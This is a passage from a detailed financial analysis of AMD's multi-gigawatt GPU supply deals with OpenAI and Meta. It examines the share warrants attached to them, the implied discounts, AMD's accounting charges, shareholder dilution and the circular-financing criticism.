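A buyer stopping partway is the hardest outcome to judge, because the intermediate milestones are unpublished. Suppose 120 million of the 160 million shares are tied to the first three gigawatts. A buyer that stopped there could have three-quarters of the shares for half of the chips, and would have only 40 million shares left to gain by continuing. If only 40 million shares are tied to the first three gigawatts, the buyer would have 120 million left to gain and a much stronger reason to order the rest.

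AMD would have sold $30 billion to $50 billion of equipment under either schedule, but it would have issued a third as many shares under the second.

#### After six gigawatts

If the buyer completed all six gigawatts, AMD would receive all the expected sales, and the buyer could receive every share, provided AMD's share price had passed the last threshold. The buyer would have a very large fleet of AMD equipment, making AMD's software and future chips important to its business, and AMD would depend heavily on the buyer. The warrant would then give the buyer no further reason to order, so AMD would have to compete for the next contract on its products and prices or offer new shares.

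### The chips and processors in each order

The first gigawatt of each deal uses chips from the same generation, but only Meta's chip is made for one customer. AMD (2026) quoted Zuckerberg saying the partnership would provide "efficient inference compute", meaning chips that run trained models cheaply. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* that Meta was an early design customer for the MI450 and that its work with AMD will also influence the MI500 series.

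OpenAI committed to chips from the MI450 series that other customers can also buy, though it still has some influence on their design. AMD said in its announcement of the deal that the companies were sharing expertise to improve their product plans, continuing work that began with the MI300X. AMD also says the companies are working together to make GPT-type models run well on the MI455X, using OpenAI's Triton, a framework for programming GPUs, with ROCm, AMD's software for running programs on its chips.

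Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reported in November that AMD had added the MI450X to the MI450 series, with less memory but the same rack throughput. Under the 8-K's wording, this chip would presumably count toward OpenAI's first gigawatt. For Meta, it would count only if it is among the "certain" products in its contract. A chip with less memory should be cheaper to make, so one gigawatt of MI450 chips could be priced quite differently from another.

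#### What customization does to Meta's cost of switching

A custom chip makes it more expensive for Meta to leave AMD. If the chip runs Meta's models for less money or electricity than a general-purpose GPU, Meta loses that saving when it buys a standard chip instead. Its engineers would also have to adapt their software to the replacement. Racks already installed would keep working, so these costs apply mainly to Meta's next order.

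Meta has tried to keep such costs down. In its announcement of the deal, Meta (2026) described a "portfolio-based approach" that combines hardware from several suppliers with its in-house chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) series. A company that already runs its software on several kinds of chip has less work when it changes the mix. Only the first gigawatt definitely uses the custom GPU, so Meta might also choose a standard AMD chip later.

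OpenAI should find it easier to switch, because its AMD chips aren't custom-made and Triton also works with Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI is also developing its own AI chips. Kovar reports that it chose AMD's server processors to work alongside the first of these, so AMD would still sell OpenAI something even if they replaced some of its GPUs.

#### What customization does to AMD's risk

AMD could sell surplus MI455X chips to another customer, such as Microsoft or Oracle. It might find no other buyer for Meta's custom chips, or have to discount them heavily. If AMD built 1.2 gigawatts of the custom chips and Meta took only the gigawatt it had promised to buy, the surplus would have a sale value of about $2 billion to $3.3 billion.

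Meta's binding commitment to buy a full gigawatt of custom chips initially protects AMD against most of the risk of making chips it would struggle to sell elsewhere. This makes the commitment worth more to AMD than one to buy standard products. Because the chips share the MI450 design, Meta's order also doesn't have to cover the whole cost of development. AMD faces a greater risk with the optional gigawatts if it starts designing or making another custom chip before Meta has ordered it.

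#### Venice and Verano

Meta agreed to be a lead customer for two of AMD's EPYC server processors, Venice and Verano. Venice is the sixth generation of EPYC and also goes into Meta's Helios racks. Verano is a later processor that AMD is designing for good performance relative to price and power use on particular workloads. Meta was already a large EPYC customer, so this part of the deal extends an existing business relationship.

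AMD hasn't published the number of Venice or Verano processors that Meta will buy. "Lead customer" usually means a company gets a product early and helps test it, which doesn't commit it to buying any particular quantity. The 8-K records a binding commitment only for Instinct GPUs and ties the warrant's purchase milestones to those GPUs, so Meta appears to earn no shares by buying EPYC processors alone. AMD didn't announce an equivalent processor arrangement in its OpenAI deal.

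### Deliveries up to December 2026

Both orders began roughly on schedule. In July 2026, AMD's new servers were in full production and due to ship within months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). OpenAI expected its first Helios racks to be online in the fourth quarter and installations to speed up through 2027.

AMD announced on October 27 that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them. Dina reports that AMD promised a broader deployment "in the near future". In the same announcement, AMD said it planned to buy $1 billion of Meta's shares. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) quotes Su as saying that Helios was "now running at Meta".

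On the analyst call a week later, Su confirmed that OpenAI and Meta had their first racks running and said that Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle did too. She said customers were running their latest models on the racks and that she expected many more installations in the fourth quarter. In Kovar's account of the call, Su mentioned no delay or change to OpenAI's or Meta's order.

AMD didn't say how many racks OpenAI or Meta had received. At the 250 kilowatts per rack assumed earlier, 100 racks would be only 2.5% of the first gigawatt. News that a customer's first racks are running shows that the product works well enough to install, but gives almost no information about when the first tranche of shares will vest.

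Meta's first racks may not contain its custom chip. Su's update referred to the MI455X, and Dina wrote in late October that Meta "will deploy" the custom GPU. Meta might be testing Helios with standard chips while AMD prepares the custom ones. If so, those racks might not count toward Meta's first gigawatt.

The pace in 2027 will matter more for the optional gigawatts. If both companies complete their first gigawatt at the end of that year, OpenAI would need to average about 1.8 gigawatts a year, and Meta about 1.6, for each to buy its other five before its warrant expires. Their combined 3.4 gigawatts a year would exceed the roughly 3 gigawatts that all of AMD's customers plan to install in 2027.

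## Calculating the discount the warrant gives

AMD and its two customers agreed to call the warrants a discount for tax purposes, and the same idea gives a way to measure their cost:

discount = (number of shares × AMD's share price) / value of the chips bought

The formula leaves out the $1.6 million that the buyer pays for the shares. AMD last closed at $164.67 before the OpenAI announcement, according to DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI offered 10% stake in AMD after AI chip supply deal* (2025), and at $196.60 before the Meta announcement, according to the financial site Fintool. The table values 160 million shares at those two prices and at $600, the threshold for the last tranche, and compares the results with the low and high estimates for a six-gigawatt order.

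| | Value of 160 million shares | Discount on a $60 billion order | Discount on a $100 billion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at $164.67 | $26.3 billion | 44% | 26% |
| Meta, at $196.60 | $31.5 billion | 52% | 31% |
| Either buyer, at $600 | $96.0 billion | 160% | 96% |

A discount above 100% means the shares are worth more than the chips, so AMD would in effect be paying the customer to take the chips. This happens once AMD's share price passes $375 for a $60 billion order, or $625 for a $100 billion order.

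AMD's price is already above the lower of those figures. The stock closed at $453.46 on November 23, 2026. Scott (2026) calculated in *AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* that the shares under each warrant were worth about $72.6 billion at that price. That is 121% of a $60 billion order, or 73% of a $100 billion one.

### Why these figures are ceilings

The calculation assumes that AMD hands over every share on the day it signs the deal, but the shares vest in stages over five years, and some may never vest. A share that might arrive by 2031 is worth no more than the same share today, so $31.5 billion is the most that Meta's warrant could have been worth at the February price.

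Even if AMD had given Meta all the shares immediately, they would have been worth slightly less than that. AMD had 1,630 million shares at the end of January 2026, according to AMD (2026). At $196.60 a share, the company was worth $320.5 billion. Adding Meta's 160 million shares would spread that value over 1,790 million shares, or $179 each, so Meta's would be worth $28.6 billion.

The $96 billion is what the shares would be worth if AMD traded at exactly $600, and they could be worth more. AMD's price had already climbed above $600 by early October 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. But at signing, the prospect of $96 billion several years later was worth much less, especially since Meta might never receive it.

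The percentages are less reliable as upper limits than the dollar amounts. If Meta earned 40 million shares for its first gigawatt and then stopped buying, it would have bought perhaps $10 billion of chips and would hold stock worth $7.9 billion at the February price. That is a 79% discount, above the 52% in the table.

All these percentages also depend on a chip price that outsiders haven't seen. The true discount is smaller if AMD charged more per gigawatt because it was also giving away shares, and larger if it cut the chip price as well.

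### Valuing one tranche

The last tranche is the least likely to vest, and a rough estimate shows how much that lowers its value. The vesting schedule is unpublished, so the figures below are assumptions:

- The last tranche of Meta's warrant has 40 million shares.
- There is a 25% chance that AMD's share price reaches $600 in time.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that Meta buys all six gigawatts and meets the other conditions.
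- Meta takes the shares four years after signing, when they trade at $600.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year for waiting and for the risk.

At $600 the tranche would be worth $24 billion. The chance of receiving it is 25% × 60%, or 15%, which gives an expected value of $3.6 billion. Discounting that at 10% a year for four years leaves about $2.5 billion. The same 40 million shares were worth $7.9 billion at the February price, so the conditions remove more than two-thirds of the value.

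The result depends heavily on the probabilities:

| Chance of reaching $600 | Chance of meeting the other conditions | Value of the tranche at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | $1.0 billion |
| 25% | 60% | $2.5 billion |
| 35% | 80% | $4.6 billion |

AMD's share price limits how high the first probability can be. At a 10% annual return, $600 in four years is worth $410 today. A 48% chance of $410 is worth about $197, which was the full price of an AMD share in February. A 48% estimate would therefore assume that the shares would be worthless in every other case, so a reasonable estimate is much lower.

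The early tranches are worth a much larger share of their ceiling. Meta has committed to buying the first gigawatt, so if the first price threshold was close to the market price, that tranche was worth nearly as much as ordinary shares. If the other tranches fall between these extremes, the whole warrant might have been worth half to two-thirds of its ceiling at signing, or $16 billion to $21 billion. That would be a discount of 16% to 21% on a $100 billion order, or 26% to 35% on a $60 billion one.

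This calculation slightly understates the discount, because it counts the risk that Meta earns fewer shares but not the risk that it buys fewer chips. If Meta were expected to buy four gigawatts on average, for $40 billion to $67 billion, the discount would be between 24% and 52%. The simple percentages in the first table are therefore less exaggerated than they look.

The last tranche is probably worth much more now than at signing. If a single close above $600 permanently satisfies the price condition, that condition is already met, and only the purchase, technical and commercial conditions remain. At $453.46 each, the 40 million shares are worth $18.1 billion, and a 60% chance of receiving them is worth $10.9 billion, more than four times the original estimate. If AMD's share price must instead be at $600 when Meta completes its purchases, it has to rise 32% from $453.46, and the tranche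 is worth less than $10.9 billion.

### How the discount grows with AMD's share price

The warrant costs AMD more if its share price rises, because more shares vest and each one is worth more. An ordinary volume discount doesn't depend on the seller's share price. If AMD gave Meta 20% off a $100 billion order, the discount would cost AMD $20 billion whether its shares trebled or halved.

Suppose the warrant has four tranches of 40 million shares each, with share-price thresholds of $200, $300, $450 and $600. In every row below, Meta buys all six gigawatts and takes its shares when AMD's stock is at its highest price.

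| AMD's share price | Shares Meta receives | Their value | Discount on $100 billion | Discount on $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 40 million | $8 billion | 8% | 13% |
| $300 | 80 million | $24 billion | 24% | 40% |
| $450 | 120 million | $54 billion | 54% | 90% |
| $600 | 160 million | $96 billion | 96% | 160% |

The share price triples from the first row to the last, and the discount grows twelvefold, although Meta has bought the same chips.

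The value can also change quickly. The two-day fall in AMD's share price that EconoTimes reported in early November 2026 took about $16 billion off the value of the shares under each warrant, about as much as the high estimate for a gigawatt of chips.

#### Who bears the cost, and when

AMD pays no cash when a customer exercises its warrant, so AMD's other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. In the $600 case, Meta's $96 billion comes from the holders of the 1.63 billion shares that existed before the deal, at about $59 a share. An investor with 1,000 shares gives up about $58,900 in that case and about $4,900 in the $200 case.

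Shareholders therefore bear most of the cost when their shares have risen substantially. An investor with 1,000 shares would have gained $403,400 as the price rose from $196.60 to $600, even after giving up the $58,900. If the price stayed at $200, the same investor would gain little but also lose little to Meta.

Investors lower what they will pay for AMD as soon as they expect the warrant shares to vest, so people who owned AMD when expectations changed bear most of the cost, not necessarily those who own it when it issues the shares. Someone who bought at $453 in November 2026 paid a price that already allowed for some dilution, so they lose only if AMD issues more shares than the market expected.

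The share count hasn't changed yet. Scott reports that AMD doesn't expect either warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of November 18, 2026, so neither buyer should receive any shares before mid-January 2027. But AMD has already booked a first charge for the warrants.

### The case that the warrants are cheap

Supporters of the deals point out that AMD gives up no shares until it gets something in return. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* calls the OpenAI warrant "a performance bet" because it vests only if OpenAI buys the chips and the market responds. The article adds that this protects AMD if OpenAI turns to the custom chips it is developing with Broadcom. Wang (2025) argues in *AMD OpenAI Partnership* that the structure lets both companies benefit if the deal succeeds, and that it secures what may be AMD's most important data-center customer. He also expects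 working closely with a leading AI lab to improve AMD's software.

Part of this argument would apply to any discount, since a 20% price cut also costs AMD nothing on chips the customer doesn't buy. The warrant also links the discount to AMD's share price, so AMD gives away least when the share price is low and its shareholders can least afford it.

The warrant also saves AMD cash, because AMD can charge more for the chips and give the customer shares later. At the end of June 2026, AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $30.3 billion in unconditional commitments, mainly to suppliers and cloud providers. More than half of those commitments fell due in the second half of 2026. A large price cut would have reduced AMD's income just as it had to pay for the components of a new product.

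AMD's managers also argued that the OpenAI deal would attract other buyers. They expected OpenAI and the customers that followed it to bring in over $100 billion of extra sales within four years, according to a Reuters report in DealStreetAsia. Strategy chief Mat Hein said "other people are going to come along with it". If one warrant brings in several customers, its cost should be spread over all their orders. The Meta deal weakens this argument, because the next customer of similar size received 160 million shares of its own.

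### The case that they are expensive

The strongest evidence for this view comes from comparing the value of the shares with AMD's profit on the chips, since AMD's revenue from them also has to cover the cost of making them. AMD's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was 54% in the quarter to June 27, 2026, before the warrants affected its results. At that margin, Meta's order would bring in $32 billion of gross profit on $60 billion of sales, or $54 billion on $100 billion.

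At the February share price, all the AMD shares covered by Meta's warrant were worth $31.5 billion, almost as much as AMD's gross profit on the smaller order. Their value would equal the gross profit on the larger order at a share price of $338, which AMD has since passed. The warrant's estimated value at signing was $16 billion to $21 billion, which looks more affordable for AMD, at 29% to 39% of the gross profit on the larger order and 49% to 65% on the smaller one.

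These percentages could be too low, because AMD's overall margin includes server processors and other established products, and a new AI rack may be less profitable. AMD also has to pay for research and overheads, and after those costs its data-center business kept 31% of its revenue as operating profit in the same quarter. At that rate, a $100 billion order would earn AMD about $31 billion in operating profit, almost exactly the value of Meta's shares in February. AMD should keep more than 31% of each additional dollar, though, because some research costs don't rise with sales.

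A commentary on Finviz about the OpenAI deal called the warrant "a king's ransom" and said the shares were worth about $34 billion on the morning of the announcement. The Briefing.com article *Advanced Micro Devices soars on massive multi-year AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026) is more measured. It accepts that the deal raises AMD's standing as an alternative to Nvidia, but questions whether Meta made firm "take-or-pay" commitments, which require payment even if it doesn't take the chips, to justify the dilution. It also warns that price cuts on top of the warrant could weaken AMD's bargaining position with other cloud companies. Meta's binding commitment covers only one gigawatt, which partly answers the first concern, but AMD hasn't published enough to settle the second.

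Paying a customer according to AMD's share price is also a problem because the price can rise for reasons unrelated to that customer. From the day before the Meta deal to November 23, 2026, AMD's share price rose 131%, and the shares under Meta's warrant gained $41 billion in value, though Meta hadn't agreed to buy any more chips in return.

Some of that rise reflects the sales that investors expect from Meta and OpenAI, but much of AMD's actual growth came from elsewhere. AMD reported that data-center revenue more than doubled in the June quarter, mainly because of EPYC processors and the older MI350 chips. EPYC sales don't appear to earn Meta or OpenAI any shares, but they help lift AMD's share price, which makes both warrants worth more. OpenAI's stock-performance test may limit this effect, but Meta's warrant has no such test.

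### How investors judged each deal

The rise in AMD's share price on each announcement day directly tests these arguments. Investors knew about both the orders and the warrants, so the change in AMD's market value is their estimate of what each deal was worth to existing shareholders after subtracting the warrant's cost. If they had thought AMD was giving away more than it would earn, the shares should have fallen.

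| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Close before the announcement | $164.67 | $196.60 |
| Price after the announcement | $203.70 | About $214 |
| Rise in the share price | 23.7% | About 9% |
| AMD shares outstanding | 1,628 million | 1,630 million |
| Rise in AMD's market value | $63.5 billion | $28.4 billion |
| 160 million shares at the earlier close | $26.3 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Rise in market value per dollar of warrant shares | $2.41 | $0.90 |

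The October share count comes from AMD, and the February price of $214 comes from Fintool. The 8% rise that SiliconANGLE reported for the Meta deal would give a slightly smaller gain of $25.6 billion.

Two published estimates are higher than those in the table. Tom's Hardware put the gain from the OpenAI deal at nearly $80 billion, which would require a share price of about $214. The $34 billion figure in the Finviz commentary implies a similar price, $212.50, so Tom's Hardware probably used a price from earlier in the day, before the shares slipped to $203.70. Fintool put the gain from the Meta deal at $31 billion, but its own share price of $214 and AMD's share count give only $28.4 billion.

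On both days, then, investors thought existing shareholders would be better off with the deal than without it, even after dilution. But their reaction can't show whether AMD could have won the same order with a warrant for 100 million shares, or with no warrant at all, so a shareholder could reasonably welcome both deals and still think that AMD gave away too many shares.

#### The weaker response to Meta

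AMD offered Meta the same number of shares as it had offered OpenAI, for the same maximum order, but AMD's market value rose less than half as much after the Meta deal. One way to compare the deals is to estimate how much of each deal's total value went to the customer. The total value is the gain to existing shareholders plus the value of the warrant.

Meta received a much larger share of the value its deal created than OpenAI did. If each warrant was worth half of its ceiling at AMD's share price after the announcement, OpenAI's deal created $79.8 billion in total, of which OpenAI received $16.3 billion, or 20%. Meta's deal created $45.5 billion, of which Meta received $17.1 billion, or 38%. If each warrant was worth its full ceiling, OpenAI received 34% and Meta 55%.

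This doesn't necessarily mean the Meta deal was worse for AMD. Investors may have expected it. AMD had said in October that other customers would follow OpenAI, so some of the value of a deal like Meta's was probably in the share price before February. Investors also learned from the OpenAI deal that a leading AI laboratory would rely on AMD's chips for a very large project. Meta's order was less of a surprise because Meta was already a major AMD customer.

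A less favorable explanation is that investors had begun to worry that other customers might ask for similar warrants. One warrant for a tenth of the company could be a special concession to win a breakthrough deal, but a second suggests a pattern. That worry would have lowered the value investors put on AMD's shares, to account for warrants it hadn't yet issued. How much each explanation contributed can't be determined from the announcement-day prices.

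Daily share moves are also a noisy measure, since they reflect market-wide changes and any excitement that later fades. AMD's shares were 3.5% lower the day before the Meta deal than at the close on the day of the OpenAI announcement.

### What Meta received compared with OpenAI

Meta's 160 million shares were worth $5.1 billion, or 19%, more at signing than OpenAI's had been, because AMD had become more valuable by February. Both warrants were for the same number of shares, about 9.8% of AMD's existing shares at the time. AMD would have needed only 134 million shares to give Meta the same dollar amount as OpenAI.

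The gap is smaller at AMD's share prices just after each announcement. OpenAI's order pushed AMD's shares up by $39, which added $6.2 billion to the value of the shares OpenAI stood to receive. Meta's order pushed them up by about $17, adding $2.8 billion. At those prices, the AMD shares Meta stood to receive were worth $34.2 billion and OpenAI's were worth $32.6 billion, a difference of 5%. Both companies could have foreseen that a large order would lift AMD's share price, so this comparison may be closer to what they thought they were getting.

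The conditions attached to the warrants widen the gap again. AMD's share price had to rise to 3.6 times its starting level for OpenAI to earn its last tranche, compared with 3.1 times for Meta. OpenAI must also pass the stock-performance test. Meta is more likely to reach the later purchase milestones because it has far more money to spend on chips. Meta's warrant was therefore probably worth at least 19% more than OpenAI's at signing, unless Meta's unpublished price thresholds are much higher.

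AMD had some reason to pay Meta more. Meta could easily afford six gigawatts of chips, so it was more likely than OpenAI to buy them. But AMD was in a stronger position in February than in October, with OpenAI's order already signed and a higher share price, so one might have expected it to offer Meta fewer shares.

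## Finding the cost in AMD's accounts and share count

AMD's accounts showed no cost for either warrant until the third quarter of 2026, which ended on September 26. AMD then booked a charge of $1,097 million for the two together, or 66 cents a share. It earned $1.46 a share that quarter under standard US accounting rules and $2.09 on its own adjusted measure, which excludes the charge. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) attributes the timing of the charge to the start of deliveries under the two deals.

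*Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026) reports net income of $2,428 million for the quarter. Dividing that by earnings of $1.46 per share gives about 1,663 million shares. The $1,097 million charge comes to 66 cents for each of those shares, so the 66-cent figure is the full charge, with no tax saving deducted. Without the charge, and still ignoring tax, AMD would have earned $3,525 million, so the charge reduced its profit by about 31%.

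The gap between AMD's two earnings figures is 63 cents, close to the 66-cent charge, but this is partly a coincidence. AMD's adjusted figure also leaves out other items, such as employees' stock compensation and the costs of past acquisitions. In the June quarter, before any warrant charge, those items made adjusted earnings 28 cents higher than standard earnings, at $1.66 compared with $1.38, according to AMD (2026). In the September quarter they must have lowered adjusted earnings by about 3 cents, because adding the 66-cent charge to standard earnings of $1.46 gives $2.12, and the adjusted figure was $2.09. Investment gains are a plausible reason, since AMD made $549 million from its long-term investments in the first half of the year.

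### How a company accounts for shares it gives a customer

When a company gives a customer cash or shares, US accounting rules generally treat them as a cut in the price of what the customer buys, unless they pay for a separate product or service that the customer supplies. The company values the shares on the day it grants them, then deducts that value from revenue as it delivers the goods that the customer buys to earn them.

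AMD deducts the discount from sales, so the cost begins when it ships chips that count toward the warrants, not when it signs the contracts or a tranche vests. AMD reported in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the June quarter that the warrants had no effect on its results for the first half of the year.

The company's classification of the warrant determines whether the cost then changes from quarter to quarter. The company keeps the grant-date value if it classifies the warrant as equity, but must revalue the warrant at the end of every quarter if it classifies it as a liability. The rules require it to report those later changes in its income statement, but outside revenue.

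AMD said in the same filing that it will classify both warrants as liabilities "until certain conditions for equity classification are met", without naming the conditions. Despite that classification, AMD will settle the warrants by issuing shares and won't owe OpenAI or Meta any cash. Once a warrant, or part of one, qualifies as equity, AMD can stop revaluing it.

#### An example at two share prices

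The oven maker from the earlier example gave a bakery chain a warrant for 100 shares, tied to the purchase of 100 ovens, or one share per oven. Suppose each oven costs $100, the shares were worth $20 each when the warrant was granted, and everyone expects the chain to earn all of them. The maker ships 25 ovens in the first quarter.

| | Share price stays at $20 | Share price rises to $50 |
|---|---|---|
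| Price of 25 ovens | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Discount deducted from revenue | $500 | $500 |
| Reported revenue | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Revaluation charge | None | $750 |
| Left to cover costs and profit | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| Liability at the end of the quarter | $500 | $1,250 |

The maker sold the same ovens at the same price in both columns, but it reports $750 less profit in the second because its own share price rose. None of the chain's shares have vested yet, since the first tranche requires 50 ovens.

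The revaluation can also produce a gain. If the maker ships no ovens to the chain in the next quarter and its share price falls from $50 to $30, the 25 shares are worth $750 instead of $1,250, and the maker reports a gain of $500.

### Where the $1,097 million belongs

AMD most likely records the charge below revenue, probably under "other income (expense), net". International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) calls the item AMD left out of adjusted earnings a "warrant revaluation". *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, calls it a non-cash fair-value adjustment. The rules above keep such adjustments out of revenue.

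AMD's revenue figures fit this reading. The company reported $8.5 billion from data centers, $3.7 billion from PCs and games, and $1.1 billion from embedded chips. These add up to $13.3 billion, which matches its reported total of $13.4 billion apart from rounding. If AMD had deducted a separate $1.1 billion charge from revenue at company level, the three divisions would have added up to about $14.5 billion. It could have deducted the charge within the data-center division instead. But adding it back for adjusted earnings would then have produced a second, higher revenue figure, and the coverage of the results gives only one.

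If this is right, the $1,097 million is only part of the warrants' cost for the quarter. AMD should also have deducted the grant-date value of the shares from its revenue, and outsiders can't see that deduction.

The $1,097 million covers both customers, and the coverage doesn't divide it between them. The warrants are equal, but the charges may not be, because each customer's part depends on how many chips AMD has shipped to it and how many shares those chips earn. If both were the same, OpenAI's part would still be slightly larger, because AMD's share price was lower when OpenAI signed and has risen more since. At a share price of $600, the rise would be $435 a share for OpenAI and $403 for Meta, and OpenAI's warrant would account for about 52% of the charge.

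AMD's share price averaged about $181 before the two announcements. If it was between $500 and $600 at the end of September, each share had gained $319 to $419, and the $1,097 million charge corresponds to roughly 2.6 million to 3.4 million shares. AMD has so far accounted for only about 1% of the 320 million shares it may have to issue under the two warrants.

### Should the adjusted figures leave it out?

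AMD has reasonable grounds for excluding the revaluation. It uses no cash, so it doesn't reduce free cash flow. It depends mainly on AMD's share price, so it is a poor measure of whether AMD sold more chips or made them more cheaply. A later fall in the share price would reverse some of the charge. Including the revaluation could also count the same cost twice, because AMD's profit will be spread over more shares once it issues the new ones.

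AMD's adjusted earnings should arguably include the cost of the warrants, because AMD gave the warrants to get sales and those earnings include the profit on those sales. Unlike the cost of a lawsuit or a factory closure, this cost will recur every quarter for as long as the warrants remain liabilities. It also reflects a real loss to AMD's other shareholders, because a customer that pays one cent for a share worth $450 gains nearly $450 at their expense, whatever the share was worth on the day of signing.

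At AMD's closing price of $453.46 on November 23, the shares under both warrants were worth $145.1 billion. At the prices before each announcement, they were worth $57.8 billion. If AMD eventually issued all of them with its stock at $453.46, it would deduct at most $57.8 billion from revenue and report the rest, at least $87.3 billion, as revaluation. Adjusted earnings would then leave out at least 60% of the cost, or 80% if the conditions halved each warrant's value at signing.

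Adjusted earnings are still useful for comparing one quarter's business with another's. A simple way to correct them for judging what an AMD share is worth is to divide them by a share count that includes the warrants. This lowers the third-quarter figure by 16%, from $2.09 to $1.75 per share. The correction is harsh on AMD in one respect, because it counts all the warrant shares but leaves out the profit on the chips OpenAI and Meta would still have to buy to earn them, which are far more than AMD has sold them so far.

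### How much of AMD the two customers could own

AMD has about 1.64 billion shares outstanding. The 320 million shares under the warrants equal about 20% of that number, but they would not give OpenAI and Meta 20% of the company, because issuing them also increases the total:

320 million / (1,640 million + 320 million) = 16.3%

Each customer would own about 8.2%. An investor who held 1% of AMD before the new shares would hold 0.84% afterward.

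That is the most dilution the warrants can cause at today's share count, before any adjustment for splits or dividends. The two customers may well earn fewer shares. AMD hasn't published the size of the tranches, so the table below is based on an assumed first tranche of 20 million shares and last tranche of 40 million for each customer.

| Outcome | New shares | OpenAI owns | Meta owns | Other shareholders own |
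|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each earns only its first tranche | 40 million | 1.2% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Each earns half its shares | 160 million | 4.4% | 4.4% | 91.1% |
| OpenAI earns its first tranche, Meta earns everything | 180 million | 1.1% | 8.8% | 90.1% |
| Each earns everything except its last tranche | 240 million | 6.4% | 6.4% | 87.2% |
| Each earns everything | 320 million | 8.2% | 8.2% | 83.7% |

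The ownership figures also assume that each customer keeps its shares. If a customer sells its shares, as both contracts allow, other investors will own them, but the dilution will be the same.

AMD can issue the shares without asking its shareholders to raise its legal limit of 4 billion shares. Buying back enough shares to offset them would be much harder. AMD had $9.2 billion left in its repurchase program at the end of June. At $453.46 a share, that would pay for about 20 million shares, or 6% of the 320 million. AMD bought back 1.1 million shares in the first half of 2026.

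The warrants reduce AMD's reported profit, but AMD doesn't yet count the shares they could add when it calculates earnings per share. For the June quarter, it based diluted earnings per share, which is meant to allow for shares it may have to issue, on 1,659 million shares. That included 27 million for employee stock plans and none for the warrants. The 1,663 million implied by the September results is also too low to include them. Accounting rules generally exclude such shares until the holder has met the conditions for receiving them.

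### AMD's share price since the deals

AMD's market value passed $1 trillion in early October 2026 when its share price rose above $600, according to Insider Monkey. With about 1.64 billion shares, AMD needs a price of roughly $610 to be worth $1 trillion. The price then fell by about a quarter in less than two months.

| Date | AMD share price |
|---|---|
| Last close before the OpenAI announcement | $164.67 |
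| October 6, 2025, OpenAI deal announced | $203.70 |
| Last close before the Meta announcement | $196.60 |
| Early October 2026 | Above $600 |
| October 30, 2026 | $504.80 |
| November 2, 2026 | $466.84 |
| November 3, 2026, third-quarter results | About $484 |
| November 23, 2026 | $453.46 |

Even after the fall, the share price on November 23 was 175% higher than before the OpenAI deal. Published estimates of the warrants' value have moved just as quickly. International Business Times put the 320 million shares at roughly $155 billion, using the close on November 3. Colliander, using a price of around $540, put them at about $170 billion the next day.

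AMD's fourth-quarter forecast, released with its third-quarter results, lifted the shares by 8% in after-hours trading. A rise of that size from $484 adds about $12 billion to the value of the shares under the warrants, or 11 times the charge AMD had just reported.

#### What passing $600 unlocked

No warrant shares vested when AMD's share price passed $600, because every tranche also depends on chip purchases and other conditions. AMD said in its report for the September quarter that no warrant shares had vested or become exercisable by September 26, according to International Business Times.

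The October peak may matter later, depending on the unpublished rule for testing the price. If one close over a threshold is enough, AMD's shares may already have met every price target in both warrants. Under a stricter rule, the peak may not have met any of them.

### What AMD's finance chief expects

Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, told analysts in November that she expected the quarterly revaluations to increase, Colliander reports. The likely reason is that AMD is about to ship more chips, and each shipment to OpenAI or Meta adds to the portion of the warrants that AMD must revalue. The company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, up from $13.4 billion, and expected its data-center AI business to overtake its server-processor business, according to 东方财富网.

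A lower share price wouldn't necessarily prevent the increase. If AMD's shares end December below their level at the end of September, AMD will record a gain on the shares it has already counted. But at $453.46 they would still be worth more than twice what they were when either customer signed, so AMD would record a charge on every newly earned share. Suppose AMD had counted 3 million shares by the end of September, when its price was $550, and counts another 9 million by the end of December, when the price has fallen 18% to $453.46. AMD would record a gain of about $290 million on the earlier shares and a charge of about $2.5 billion on the new ones, measured against the average signing price of $181. The net charge would be about $2.2 billion, about twice the third-quarter figure.

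Dilution will come later, and AMD expects to say more about its timing during 2027. It could announce then that the first tranche won't become exercisable until 2028, while the charges continue to reduce its reported earnings every quarter.

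## Judging whether the warrants finance the purchases

Critics of the deals accuse AMD of circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money or equity that helps pay for the supplier's own products. Such sales are weaker evidence of demand and may stop when the funding does.

The AI Report's *The OpenAI x AMD Deal* (2025) calls AMD "OpenAI's banker" and argues that AMD is paying for the whole purchase with equity, because 160 million shares at $600 would be worth $96 billion, about as much as the hardware. Evans (2025), in *12 October 2025*, an issue of a technology newsletter, compared the deal to the $100 billion "vendor-finance" deal OpenAI had made with Nvidia. In November 2026, after AMD had booked its first charge for the warrants, Colliander reported that critics saw such deals as a sign of how circular the AI boom had become.

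The accusation amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AMD gives the customer shares.
2. The customer can turn the shares into cash.
3. The customer uses the cash to pay for AMD's chips.
4. AMD's own shares therefore pay for part of its sales.

### Getting the shares and selling them

Neither buyer has any AMD shares from its warrant yet, and each must buy a gigawatt of chips to earn the first ones. Both should then be able to sell the shares easily, because the contracts restrict sales of the warrants much more than sales of the shares. A first tranche of 20 million shares, the size assumed earlier, would be worth about $9.1 billion at the November 23 price of $453.46.

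The cash would come from stock-market investors, not from AMD. Nvidia, by contrast, planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which could then have spent the money on Nvidia's systems.

The published contracts don't require a buyer to spend the proceeds from selling the shares on chips. But those proceeds could still free up other cash for chips, so tracing the money wouldn't settle much. A better test is whether the buyer could have paid for the chips without the shares.

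### OpenAI's ability to pay

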